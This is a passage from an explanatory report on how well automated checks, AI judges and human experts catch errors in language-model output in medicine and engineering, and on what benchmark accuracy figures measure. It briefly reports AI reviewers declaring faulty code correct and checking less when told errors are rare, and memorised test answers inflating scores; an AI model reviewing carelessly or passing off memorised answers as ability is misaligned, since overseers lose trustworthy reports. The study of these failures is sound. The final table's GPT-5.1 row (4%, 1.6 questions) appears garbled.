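These scores are too low to save clinicians any work. To find 90% of the incomplete answers with the judges' help, clinicians would have to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, and reading 90% at random would find about as many.

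Judges often reached the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician flagged a missing warning against lifting weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge flagged a missing list of warning signs and conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Software that revised the answer using the judge's comments would still have left out the warning about weights.

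None of the three judges was among the strongest models by December 2026, and a stronger one may detect more. But the judge's task probably makes a bigger difference. The marking model in the NOHARM study did well, but it could compare each answer with actions that physicians had already rated. DeLucia's judges mostly had to identify the missing item themselves. When they used model-generated checklists for the 540 answers, they scored 0.50 to 0.51, no better than chance. An expert's checklist makes an omission much easier to detect, provided the expert included the item.

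### Formal proof

Formal proof can cover every possible case, but only for something people can describe mathematically, such as a computer program. An engineer or a model states a property in a precise language, for example that whenever the liquid level is below 20%, the program commands the valve to close. A model then writes a proof, and a small program called a proof checker tests each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that hallucinations hardly matter here because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

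The largest recent example is in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October with the startup Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects.

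According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, each program exits normally without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks. This is a strong guarantee against a common kind of security flaw, but it doesn't cover whether the output is right, so a dose calculator with the same guarantee could still return ten times the correct dose for every patient.

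In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to state which properties of their software they have proved instead of calling it "formally verified". Humans still need to review the definitions and the model of the machine, because a mistake in either can undermine a valid proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing from a company that verifies software, similarly argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as models make proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions.

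If the storage tank in the valve example is safe only when the valve closes at 30%, the tank can burst even though the proof about 20% is valid. The proof also covers only the command, not whether the valve moves. A HAZOP team would have to find both problems, because a proof checker cannot detect that the team has chosen the wrong level or forgotten that valves stick.

### Matching checks to errors

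Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found repeated reports of missed rare hazards, implicit assumptions and weak safeguards. They propose recording the sources and assumptions behind each item in a safety analysis, which would give software more to check. For example, a worksheet row that says only "relief valve" leaves out the assumption that the valve is large enough for the escaping gas. If the row states this assumption, software can look for the valve's capacity in its data sheet.

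The table gives estimates of how useful each check is against each kind of error, based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. Repetition and comparison between models share a column because both detect errors by finding answers that differ.

| Kind of error | Fixed rules | Retrieved text | Repetition or a second model | Model judge | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Only if physically impossible | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
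| Invented source | Often, by database lookup | Often | Often | Sometimes | No |
| Misreported source | No | Often | Rarely | Only if given the source | No |
| Wrong number | Often | If the number is in a document | Sometimes | Sometimes | In software, if the property covers it |
| Outdated rule | If there is a list of current editions | Only if the collection is up to date | Rarely | Rarely | No |
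| Misplaced confidence | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| **Omission (hardest)** | Only against a checklist | Only if the source contains the item | Rarely | Rarely without a checklist | Only if the property requires the item |
| **Wrong assumption (hardest)** | Only if a rule covers it | Only if the answer states it | Rarely | Rarely | No, the proof may rest on it |

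## Which errors do expert reviewers catch, and which do they miss?

Automated checks are weakest at finding omissions and wrong assumptions, so organisations usually rely on experts to catch them. In the most direct test so far, doctors failed to correct about two thirds of the faulty drafts they reviewed. Engineering students did much better on a simpler task, but nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with practising engineers.

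### Doctors checking drafted replies

In April 2025, *npj Digital Medicine* published a simulation by Biro and colleagues, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary-care doctors each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

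- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error, according to a summary by epocrates, a clinical reference service. Only one doctor caught all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited, so for every error, at least four doctors edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital therefore can't rely on edits as proof of careful review.

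PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 90% of the doctors found the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, doctors may miss an even larger share of errors in a clinic where errors are rarer than the study's 4 in 18 drafts, but the study did not vary the error rate to test this.

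Only five of the 20 doctors caught the child's ketoacidosis. All 20 worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed it when writing their own replies, but it is hard to believe that 15 would have, given the child's textbook signs.

### Wrong advice and trained doctors

One possible remedy is to teach doctors how language models go wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in *NEJM AI*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. The trial ran from June to August 2025. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, now an old model, alongside their usual resources. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for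 three of the six cases.

The main score gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. Akhtar and colleagues (2025) set out these criteria in advance in *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration.

| | Sound advice | Flawed advice in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

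These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the second group's six cases came with good advice. If that group did as well on those three cases as the first group did overall, it averaged about 62% on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may not have seen the flawed advice.

The trial shows that doctors are still prone to automation bias after 20 hours of training, even when consulting the assistant is optional. It can't show how much the training helped, because all 44 doctors had it. Untrained doctors might have done even worse, so the trial isn't evidence that training doesn't work, though it is sometimes read that way.

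Experience also helps reviewers catch errors, but even experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions did not come from a language model, and real systems may be wrong less often.

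Some researchers think that experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge things they knew little about. This is a reasonable objection to much of the older evidence, but it doesn't explain Biro's result, because answering patients is part of a primary-care doctor's job. However, no patient could be harmed in Biro's simulation, and the doctors may take more care with real patients.

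### Engineering students and practising engineers

Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 the same physics questions a hundred times. To test whether people could spot its mistakes, they also showed 38 engineering students at Duke University four of its solutions, two right and two wrong, and asked whether each was correct.

| | Wrong solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Students accepted | 6 | 60 |
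| Students rejected | 70 | 16 |

The false acceptance rate was 7.9% (6 of 76) and the false rejection rate was 21.1% (16 of 76). According to one sentence in the paper's results, the students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, but the counts show the opposite.

The students' task was much easier than the doctors'. They had four short problems, each with a list of possible answers, and they were asked directly whether each solution was correct. Half of the solutions were wrong, so rejecting one was not unusual. They could also solve each problem themselves and compare answers. The doctors had 18 messages to answer, and looking for errors was only part of that work. Two of their four errors were failures to recognise a danger, and the doctors had no list of options to remind them of it.

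The more often students used AI, the less accurately they judged the solutions. The correlation was moderate (−0.36) and comes from a small sample, but the results of a much larger experiment are consistent with it. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes a trial in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers saw unfairly harsh grades. They were less likely to correct the grades if they came from AI than if they came from another teacher. Teachers who considered themselves confident with technology were among the least likely to object.

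There is very little evidence about practising engineers. *DUCTILE* (2026), a trial of an assistant for engineering analysis, had two participants and warns against generalising from them. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) put 92 people in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant and gave one group an AI support system. Most of them were students, and the study was designed to compare kinds of support, not to test whether operators notice bad advice.

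Engineers say they check. In *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), a survey by the online calculator company Omni Calculator, 89% said they verify every result and 52% said they use rough estimates to catch hallucinations. Such surveys don't measure how many errors the checks find. A rough estimate would expose the 1,902 psi answer in the drilling example, but probably not the 7,800 psi answer.

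### Why reviewers miss errors

Many errors are invisible to someone who reads only the draft. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on drafts about companies' accounts, varying how many individual lines it could look up in them. With 25 faulty drafts at each number of lookups, the reviewer caught none without lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may catch some errors by reading alone, because an experienced engineer would notice an implausible number.

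Looking things up takes time that the assistant was supposed to save. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify. This is another reason for an assistant to give the source of each number.

Expecting few errors also makes a reviewer check less. When *Counting the Bandages* told its AI reviewer that 3% of drafts were faulty, although the true rate was 30%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft. This fits Biro's explanation for the doctors' lapses, though the experiment tested a model rather than people.

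Fluent prose and plausible citations can persuade a reviewer to abandon a correct answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered 16 dermatology questions each. They answered alone, then could revise each answer after seeing the answer and citations given by an assistant that ran on Llama 4 Scout with retrieval. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the cases where only the doctor or only the assistant was right at first.

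| | A citation seemed to support the assistant | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong and adopted the assistant's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor was right and resisted the assistant's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors were right to pay attention to citations, since the assistant was more often correct when its citations seemed to support its answer. But relying on citations could mislead them when a citation only seemed to support a wrong answer. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may also have been more plausible in themselves, and the cell with 8 of 23 is small. Even so, a reviewer who checks only whether a citation looks relevant is unlikely to catch a misreported source. The same habit may help explain why peer reviewers leave so many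 invented references in place.

Chanda's doctors also rejected good advice. They kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where the assistant was right, and gave up a right answer in only 17 where it was wrong, although a single error of the second kind could do more harm. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, similarly found that doctors who used GPT-4 did no better than doctors without it, though the model did better by itself.

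A draft also affects how reviewers spend their effort. Siddique estimates, without having measured it, that engineers reviewing an AI-written hazard analysis spend 60–70% of their effort verifying what is in it and the rest looking for what is missing. Unlike checking a list, searching for new hazards has no clear end. Siddique also suggests that engineers may doubt a hazard they thought of themselves if the draft doesn't include it. For example, an engineer might wonder whether a storage tank's relief valve could freeze shut, see nothing about it in the draft and assume it is unimportant.

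Omissions are common in the drafts reviewers see. In a 2026 study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarised in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, 25 of 100 clinical summaries left something out and only 2 contained a hallucination. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, point out that doctors caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate in a test with planted errors. Those doctors could compare the draft with what the patient had written. A HAZOP team has no text that lists the plant's hazards, so omissions are probably harder for the team to find.

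AI judges are poor at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues found that they did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the best method still found only 37% of the notes with omissions. Human reviewers might also catch more omissions if they wrote down what a reply must cover before reading the draft.

### When experts disagree

Experts don't always agree on what counts as an error. In Siddique's example, a robot arm's unexpected movement is of low severity in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of someone with dementia. A reviewer thinking of the factory will reject a "critical" rating that is correct for the home.

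An expert's own work is not a perfect standard either. Fox and colleagues used language models to compare 98 clinicians' reference notes with transcripts of the consultations. They found at least one material discrepancy in every note, and an average of 7 to 11 per note, depending on the collection. The comparison was strict, and some discrepancies may be details that a doctor sensibly left out of a short note.

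Written criteria reduce some of this disagreement. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the severity of errors without a rubric, the models' agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a rubric it was 0.66, although the second test used a different pair of models and more items. Two clinicians who applied the rubric to separate samples matched the existing grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

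Reviewers should record whether they think a draft is wrong or would just have written it differently. If both count as corrections, a reviewer with strong preferences about style will seem to catch more errors than one who fixes only the dangerous ones. When two experts still disagree about a safety question after stating their assumptions, the disagreement may be the most useful result of the review, because it often reveals a fact about the plant or the patient that nobody has checked.

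### Remedies and their measured effects

Forming their own answer first should protect reviewers from anchoring on the AI's draft, but the evidence is mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both doctors and the public deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 US doctors and a customised GPT-4, now a very old model. Doctors who saw the assistant's answer first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

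The two results are compatible. GPT-4 scored higher than the doctors on these cases, so deferring to it usually helped, and the trial had no planted errors to test what happens when deferring is a mistake. Answering first doesn't always prevent that mistake, since all the doctors in Chanda's study did so and some still abandoned right answers.

In a sample of cases from Everett's trial where the assistant saw the doctor's three diagnoses before giving its own, its answer also included all three 48% of the time. When it answered first, this happened in only 3% of cases, so an assistant that has seen the expert's answer is a poor source of independent opinion. Of the two arrangements Siddique recommends for hazard studies, merging independent lists therefore looks safer than asking the assistant to find gaps in the team's list.

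*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning on 72 doctors trained to use AI, who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw neither (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the signal from that of the accuracy figure. The signal may work less well on a model's natural mistakes than on planted errors, because other models are more likely to share the natural ones.

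**A second reviewer.** Biro's figures allow a rough estimate of what a second doctor would add. If 13 of 20 doctors missed an error, the chance that two of them picked at random both missed it is

$$\frac{13}{20}\times\frac{12}{19} \approx 41\%$$

If 15 of 20 doctors missed an error, the chance that two of them picked at random would both miss it is 55%. A second reviewer would therefore cut the share of missed errors from 65–75% to 41–55%, provided that both doctors worked separately and the clinic acted on any error that either one caught. In practice, each may take less care because a colleague is also checking.

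Tests of AI reviewers show a similar pattern. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a single AI reviewer found 57% of the defects in five files and a panel of three found 84%. If all three had been as good as the single reviewer and had missed defects independently, they would have found 92%. The shortfall suggests that the reviewers tended to miss some of the same defects, although five files is a very small test. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which an AI reviewer checked a function that used the wrong interpolation method. In all five runs, the reviewer raised a different concern and declared the code correct.

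An organisation can plant known errors in the drafts its reviewers receive and count how many they catch. This gives it a catch rate for its own staff and work, which no published study can. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but Biro's study used them only to measure doctors' performance. The errors have to resemble the assistant's real mistakes, because a reviewer who notices a dose of 5,000 tablets may still miss a dose that is double the correct one. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the draft reaches a patient or an industrial plant.

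### How many errors remain?

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches and corrects 30% of the wrong ones, about the same share as Biro's doctors. The number that get through is

$$50 \times (1-0.30) = 35$$

The residual error rate is 3.5%, compared with 5% before the review.

A reviewer as strict as the Duke students would let only 4 of the 50 wrong drafts through, but would also reject about 200 of the 950 correct ones. Four out of five rejections would be mistakes. Colleagues would soon complain, and the reviewer would probably start accepting more drafts, including more of the wrong ones.

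Now suppose an automated check catches 60% of the wrong drafts before the original reviewer sees them. The number left is

$$50 \times (1-0.60) \times (1-r)$$

where *r* is the reviewer's catch rate on the errors that the check missed. This may be very different from the reviewer's overall rate of 30%, which amounts to 15 of the 50 errors. The result depends on how far those 15 overlap with the 30 that the check catches.

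| Overlap between check and reviewer | Caught by the check | Added by the reviewer | Wrong drafts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| As expected by chance | 30 | 6 | 14 |
| Complete | 30 | 0 | 20 |

In engineering, the number of errors that both the engineer and the range check miss is likely to be closer to 20 than to 5, because a range check mostly catches errors that an engineer would notice anyway. Many people would multiply the two miss rates and expect 14, but that calculation assumes the two checks are independent. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists make a related mistake, treating their own information and an AI's predictions as independent when they are not.

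The reviewer may also relax after learning that every draft has passed a check. An organisation can measure the combined effect by planting errors. If it plants 100, the check misses 40 and the reviewer catches 4 of those 40, then *r* is 10% and about 18 of the original 50 wrong drafts would get through.

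## What does a reported accuracy figure measure?

The estimate of 18 wrong drafts assumes an error rate of 5%. Any measured error rate depends on four choices: the test cases, the reference answers, the rule for awarding points, and the unit counted, which may be a sentence, an answer or a whole document. Changing one or two of these can change the result a great deal. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, on two editions of MedCalc-Bench, the benchmark of medical calculations. With the same prompt and the same ability to run code, it scored 62.6% on the original edition and 80.5% on a revised one. Anthropic had reported 54.4% for the same model without naming the edition.

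### Sentences, answers and documents

Suppose 1% of the sentences an assistant writes are wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that a 50-sentence report contains at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

A vendor who counts correct sentences could call this assistant 99% accurate, while a manager who counts flawless reports would get 61%. For 99% of reports to be flawless, the error rate per sentence would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02%.

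A given sentence error rate affects fewer reports if errors cluster. If one wrong depth always spoils a block of five sentences, the same 1% rate puts errors in only about 10% of reports, though each of those has at least five wrong sentences. Testers who want to know how many reports contain errors therefore have to count those reports directly.

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* reports that, on the same 1,100 cases, one system extracted 97.47% of the required values correctly but got only 86.73% of its final answers right. The benchmark's calculators need about six values each on average, and 0.9747 to the sixth power is about 86%, close to the reported share of correct answers. The close match is partly luck, because a wrong value doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, and a faulty calculator can give a wrong answer even when all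 the values are right.

### The mix of cases

Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.8% on one petroleum benchmark and 62.3% on another, probably mainly because the two benchmarks contain different questions. A score also depends on how much weight each kind of question gets. The revised MedCalc-Bench has 20 questions for each of 55 calculators, according to *Medmarks*, so a calculator that doctors rarely need counts as much as one they use every day.

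An average can be misleading for a particular ward if the ward uses a different mix of calculations from the test. With formulas and code, GPT-4o-mini got 73% of equations right but only 50% of point scores. If each of 36 equations and 19 point scores counts equally, the average is 65%. A ward that uses point scores for four calculations in five should expect about 55%.

The help testers give the model also affects the score. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, supplying the formulas raised GLM-4.6V's score from 51.9% to 81.5%. The higher score is the better guide for a hospital whose assistant has a library of formulas.

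### Wrong reference answers

Older models helped produce the original reference answers in MedCalc-Bench. GPT-3.5 matched patients' notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values, and ordinary scripts calculated the results. The benchmark's creators reviewed the 1,047 test cases by hand, but many errors remained.

One case concerned a man with diabetes whose blood was dangerously acidic. The question asked for his anion gap, which rises when certain acids build up in the blood, corrected for albumin, a blood protein. His note gave no albumin level. GPT-4 used his haemoglobin level, 17.1, as if it were albumin, which produced the reference answer:

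$$136 - (101 + 5) + 2.5 \times (4 - 17.1) = -2.75$$

Without the correction, his anion gap was 30, far above normal, so the reference answer hid the emergency. The scoring would give a point to a model that repeated GPT-4's mistake and none to a model that pointed out the missing albumin level.

Ye and colleagues at Stanford looked for such errors in three stages. They first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, each reference answer and an account of how the benchmark had produced it. They ran this check five times per case and flagged an answer if at least four runs reported an error. They flagged 279 answers (26.6%), spread over 40 of the 55 calculators. A doctor on the team chose seven flagged cases from his own field and agreed with the model in all seven.

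In the second stage, Gemini received only the note and the question and computed its own answer using search and code. Its five runs agreed closely enough to settle 887 cases. In 220 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and Gemini classified another 66 as having no valid answer. That makes 286 suspect answers, or 27.3% of the 1,047. The 160 unsettled cases may well include more errors.

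Ye and colleagues take the similar totals from the two stages as a sign that the result does not depend on a particular set-up. This is only mildly reassuring, because both stages used the same model, Gemini. If Gemini misapplied a scoring rule, it could produce the same false positive in both stages.

Three of the paper's authors, all physicians, provided the more independent check by working out answers to 50 disputed cases. One doctor handled each case, mostly without seeing either existing answer. Their answers matched the recomputed answer in 37 cases, the original in 10, and neither in at least three.

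The team drew these 50 cases from those with the largest disagreements, so the result doesn't mean that only 20% of the original answers are right. If doctors rejected 80% of all 286 suspect answers, 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test. The true share could be lower, because the largest disagreements may be the most likely to involve an error in the original. It could also be higher, because no doctor checked the other 761 cases. The recomputed answers are also an imperfect standard, since the doctors disagreed with 13 of the 50.

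Some questions have more than one defensible answer. One example is converting 80 mg of methadone a day to the equivalent dose of morphine. The conversion factor is 12 in older US guidance, which gives 960 mg, and 4.7 in current guidance, which gives 376 mg. Ye and colleagues found that some states still publish the older rule. Other questions require a score based on notes that cover months of illness, but do not specify which day the score should describe.

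### Training on the corrected answers

Developers also use benchmark answers to train models, so errors in the answers can affect what the models learn. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 cases. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recomputed ones. On the 887 settled test cases, without tools, the first copy scored 62.6% and the second scored 71.4%.

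The gain probably overstates how much the second copy improved. The team marked both copies against Gemini's recomputed answers, and had trained the second on answers from the same source. "Unknown" was also the right answer to 66 of the 887 questions, and the first copy had never been rewarded for that answer. That alone could account for up to 7.4 of the nearly nine points. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of reference answers can change a measured score substantially, but weaker evidence that the second copy would be more useful to doctors.

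Wrong reference answers also limit how high an accurate model can score. If 22% to 27% of the original answers are wrong, a perfect calculator would score only 73% to 78% on that edition. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* lists a system that scored 74% after training on the benchmark's own training cases. That system may be nearly perfect, or it may have learned to repeat some of the benchmark's wrong answers.

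The revised edition is better, but the same audit found over 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. In one calculator, a misspelt variable name removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it.

Such faults matter more as models improve. GPT-5.2, with search and code, solved 140 of the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V had got wrong even with the formulas and extra guidance. Of the 58 it missed, the audit attributed 19 to the reference answers or the marking and classed 10 as ambiguous. This split is approximate because the audit relied partly on GPT-5.2's own assessment of those cases. But if about half of a strong model's apparent errors are not clearly its own, a difference of a point or two between leading models may have little to do with their ability.

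### Refusals, unanswerable questions and severity

Suppose an assistant receives 100 questions about doses, answers 70 correctly and 10 wrongly, and refuses the other 20. Its accuracy is 70% over all questions, or 87.5% over the questions it answered. If the testers count every refusal as a safe outcome, they can report 90%. A buyer needs the number of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals to compare this assistant with one that never refuses.

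The original MedCalc-Bench gave no credit for refusing to answer, even when a question had no valid answer and refusing was correct. Another of its questions asked for a sodium reading corrected for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The formula still produced a number, 139.392, which became the reference answer. With no credit for refusals, an assistant that correctly refused all such questions would lose 7.4% of the marks on the 887 settled cases. If testers credited refusals instead, an assistant that always gave a number would lose the same 7.4%.

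Ye and colleagues recommend keeping unanswerable questions in the test and making "unknown" their reference answer. Testers should then report wrongly refused questions separately from unanswerable questions that the assistant answered. A single score may not show that an assistant refuses often but at the wrong times.

Most scoring rules also ignore how severe an error is. In MedCalc-Bench, a dose conversion 6% too high, just outside the tolerance, and a tenfold overdose each count as one wrong answer. Counting dangerous errors separately, as the NOHARM study of medical advice did, would distinguish the two.

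A scoring rule can measure the wrong quality. HAZOP worksheets written by models scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but at most 37% of their scenarios were valid. If a model does the scoring, the score won't reflect errors that the model tends to miss.

### Questions seen in training

A model can answer a test question from memory if the question and its answer were in its training text. Memorised answers raise a score in the same way as lucky guesses. If a model can work out the answers to 60% of the questions and has memorised the answers to 25%, spread evenly over those it can and can't work out, it scores 60% + (40% × 25%) = 70%, but it will get only 60% of new questions right.

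Developers find it hard to keep test questions out of training text. Once a benchmark is public, people copy it into repositories, forums and other datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) explains. MedCalc-Bench has been public since 2024, and a model that had memorised its original answers would be marked correct even for the impossible anion gap.

One way to estimate the effect is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. *LiveMedBench* (2026) did this with medical cases for 38 models, and 32 of them scored lower on cases published after their cutoff than on the full set. The largest fall was 3.99%, for Kimi K2.

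The full set included the newer cases, so the comparison understates the gap between older and newer cases. But some newer cases may need medical knowledge that did not exist when the developers trained the model, which would lower its score even if it had memorised nothing. Doctors will ask about new patients, so the score on newer cases is more useful whatever caused the drop.

The effect can be much larger. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models answered 208 forecasting questions, some about events that happened before the models' training cutoffs. They were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on those questions than on the rest, probably because their training text included news of the outcomes. On the 94 uncontaminated questions alone, Claude Opus ranked ninth instead of second, and the small Llama 3.1 8B ranked sixth instead of fourteenth. Some of these changes in rank could be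 due to chance, because 94 questions is a small sample.

Not every test shows a drop. In *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions from sources published after their training cutoff as on older ones. But some samples were tiny, with only three such questions for GPT-5.4. In software, *BenchChecker* (2026) found that closed models scored significantly lower on bug-fixing tasks they were unlikely to have seen. Since the effect varies so much, a buyer can't correct published scores by a standard amount. An organisation can largely avoid the problem by writing its own questions and keeping them private.

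### A reservoir system's 94.8% and 96.2%

In *Intelligent Reservoir Decision Support*, Mahjour and Mahjour (2025) describe a system that helps engineers manage reservoirs, the underground rock that holds oil and gas. It combines GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are all old models now, with retrieval from over 50,000 petroleum documents. They report 94.8% retrieval precision and 96.2% "safety reliability", but explain only the first figure in enough detail to interpret it.

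| | Retrieval precision (94.8%) | Safety reliability (96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 12,000 technical queries | 1,247 scenarios from incident reports, safety audits and simulations |
| Reference answers | Experts' judgements of which documents were relevant | Not explained |
| Scoring rule | Share of the five documents returned for each query that were relevant | Not explained |
| Unit | One document | Apparently one scenario |

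A document was relevant if it contained the information needed to answer the query, so the 94.8% measures the search and not the answers. The system could find five relevant documents and misread all of them. Precision also does not count documents the search failed to return, so a missing safety bulletin would not lower it.

The figure also doesn't show how many queries went wrong. The 5.2% of documents that were irrelevant could all have come from 5.2% of the queries, for which the search found nothing useful. Or 26% of the queries could each have returned one irrelevant document. Mahjour and Mahjour link the irrelevant documents to ambiguous or colloquial queries, which suggests that they are concentrated in certain queries. An engineer who types a hurried question from a rig might get much worse results than average.

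They also checked whether 500 documents from the collection were accurate and up to date, and 96% met current standards. At that rate, about 2,000 of the 50,000 documents would not, so a user would still have to check which edition an answer came from.

The safety figure is much harder to interpret. It may not be a pass rate, because the paper gives a margin of ±3.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for 1,247 independent passes and fails would be about ±1. If it is a pass rate, the system failed about 47 scenarios, and a safety manager would need to know whether those failures were minor paperwork errors or missed gas leaks.

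Other safety results in the paper are hard to reconcile. One table gives a hazard identification rate of 96.8% and a false negative rate of 0.3%, but a system that identifies 96.8% of hazards misses 3.2%. Both figures could be right if the false negative rate covers only high-risk hazards, but the paper defines neither rate. The text also says the system prevented 23 incidents, while the table seems to show that incidents fell from 156 to 23.

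Mahjour and Mahjour warn that the 96.2% figure is best read as an upper bound, because the finding of no reportable high-risk misses relies on 18 months of self-reported incidents. The caution is sensible, but a lack of reported incidents in the field can't explain how the 1,247 scenarios were scored.

A more basic problem is that the system as described could not have been running for 18 months. The paper appeared in September 2025 and specifies a version of Claude from May 2025 and one of Gemini from June 2025. Either earlier models produced most of the field results or the account of the trial is wrong. One subsection also begins "Based on the code provided, here's the revised subsection", which looks like leftover text from a chatbot's reply. This doesn't prove that the figures are false, but a company should ask for the individual scenarios and their scores before relying on the figures.

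A more useful safety test would have engineers list the serious hazards in each scenario before they see the system's output, then count how many the system misses.

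## How much evidence does an accuracy claim need?

A test with suitable cases, correct reference answers and fair marking can still give a misleading score if it has too few cases. With a few dozen questions, the worse of two assistants can easily score higher by luck. Showing that an error happens less than once in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 checked cases.

### A lead of two questions

In 2026, the Houston company Collide introduced RIGGS, a language model for oil and gas professionals. Energy Capital's *Houston AI startup rolls out platform to reshape oil and gas workflows* gives the scores that Collide reported for RIGGS and three general models on 40 questions from a petroleum engineering exam. RIGGS had a library of industry information and a validation layer, but the article doesn't specify whether the other models had search or calculation tools. The developers of those models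 had released newer ones by December.

| System | Reported score | Questions right | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGGS | 67.5% | 27 | 52–80% |
| Grok 4 | 62.5% | 25 | 47–76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.5% | 21 | 37–67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4% | 1.6 | – |

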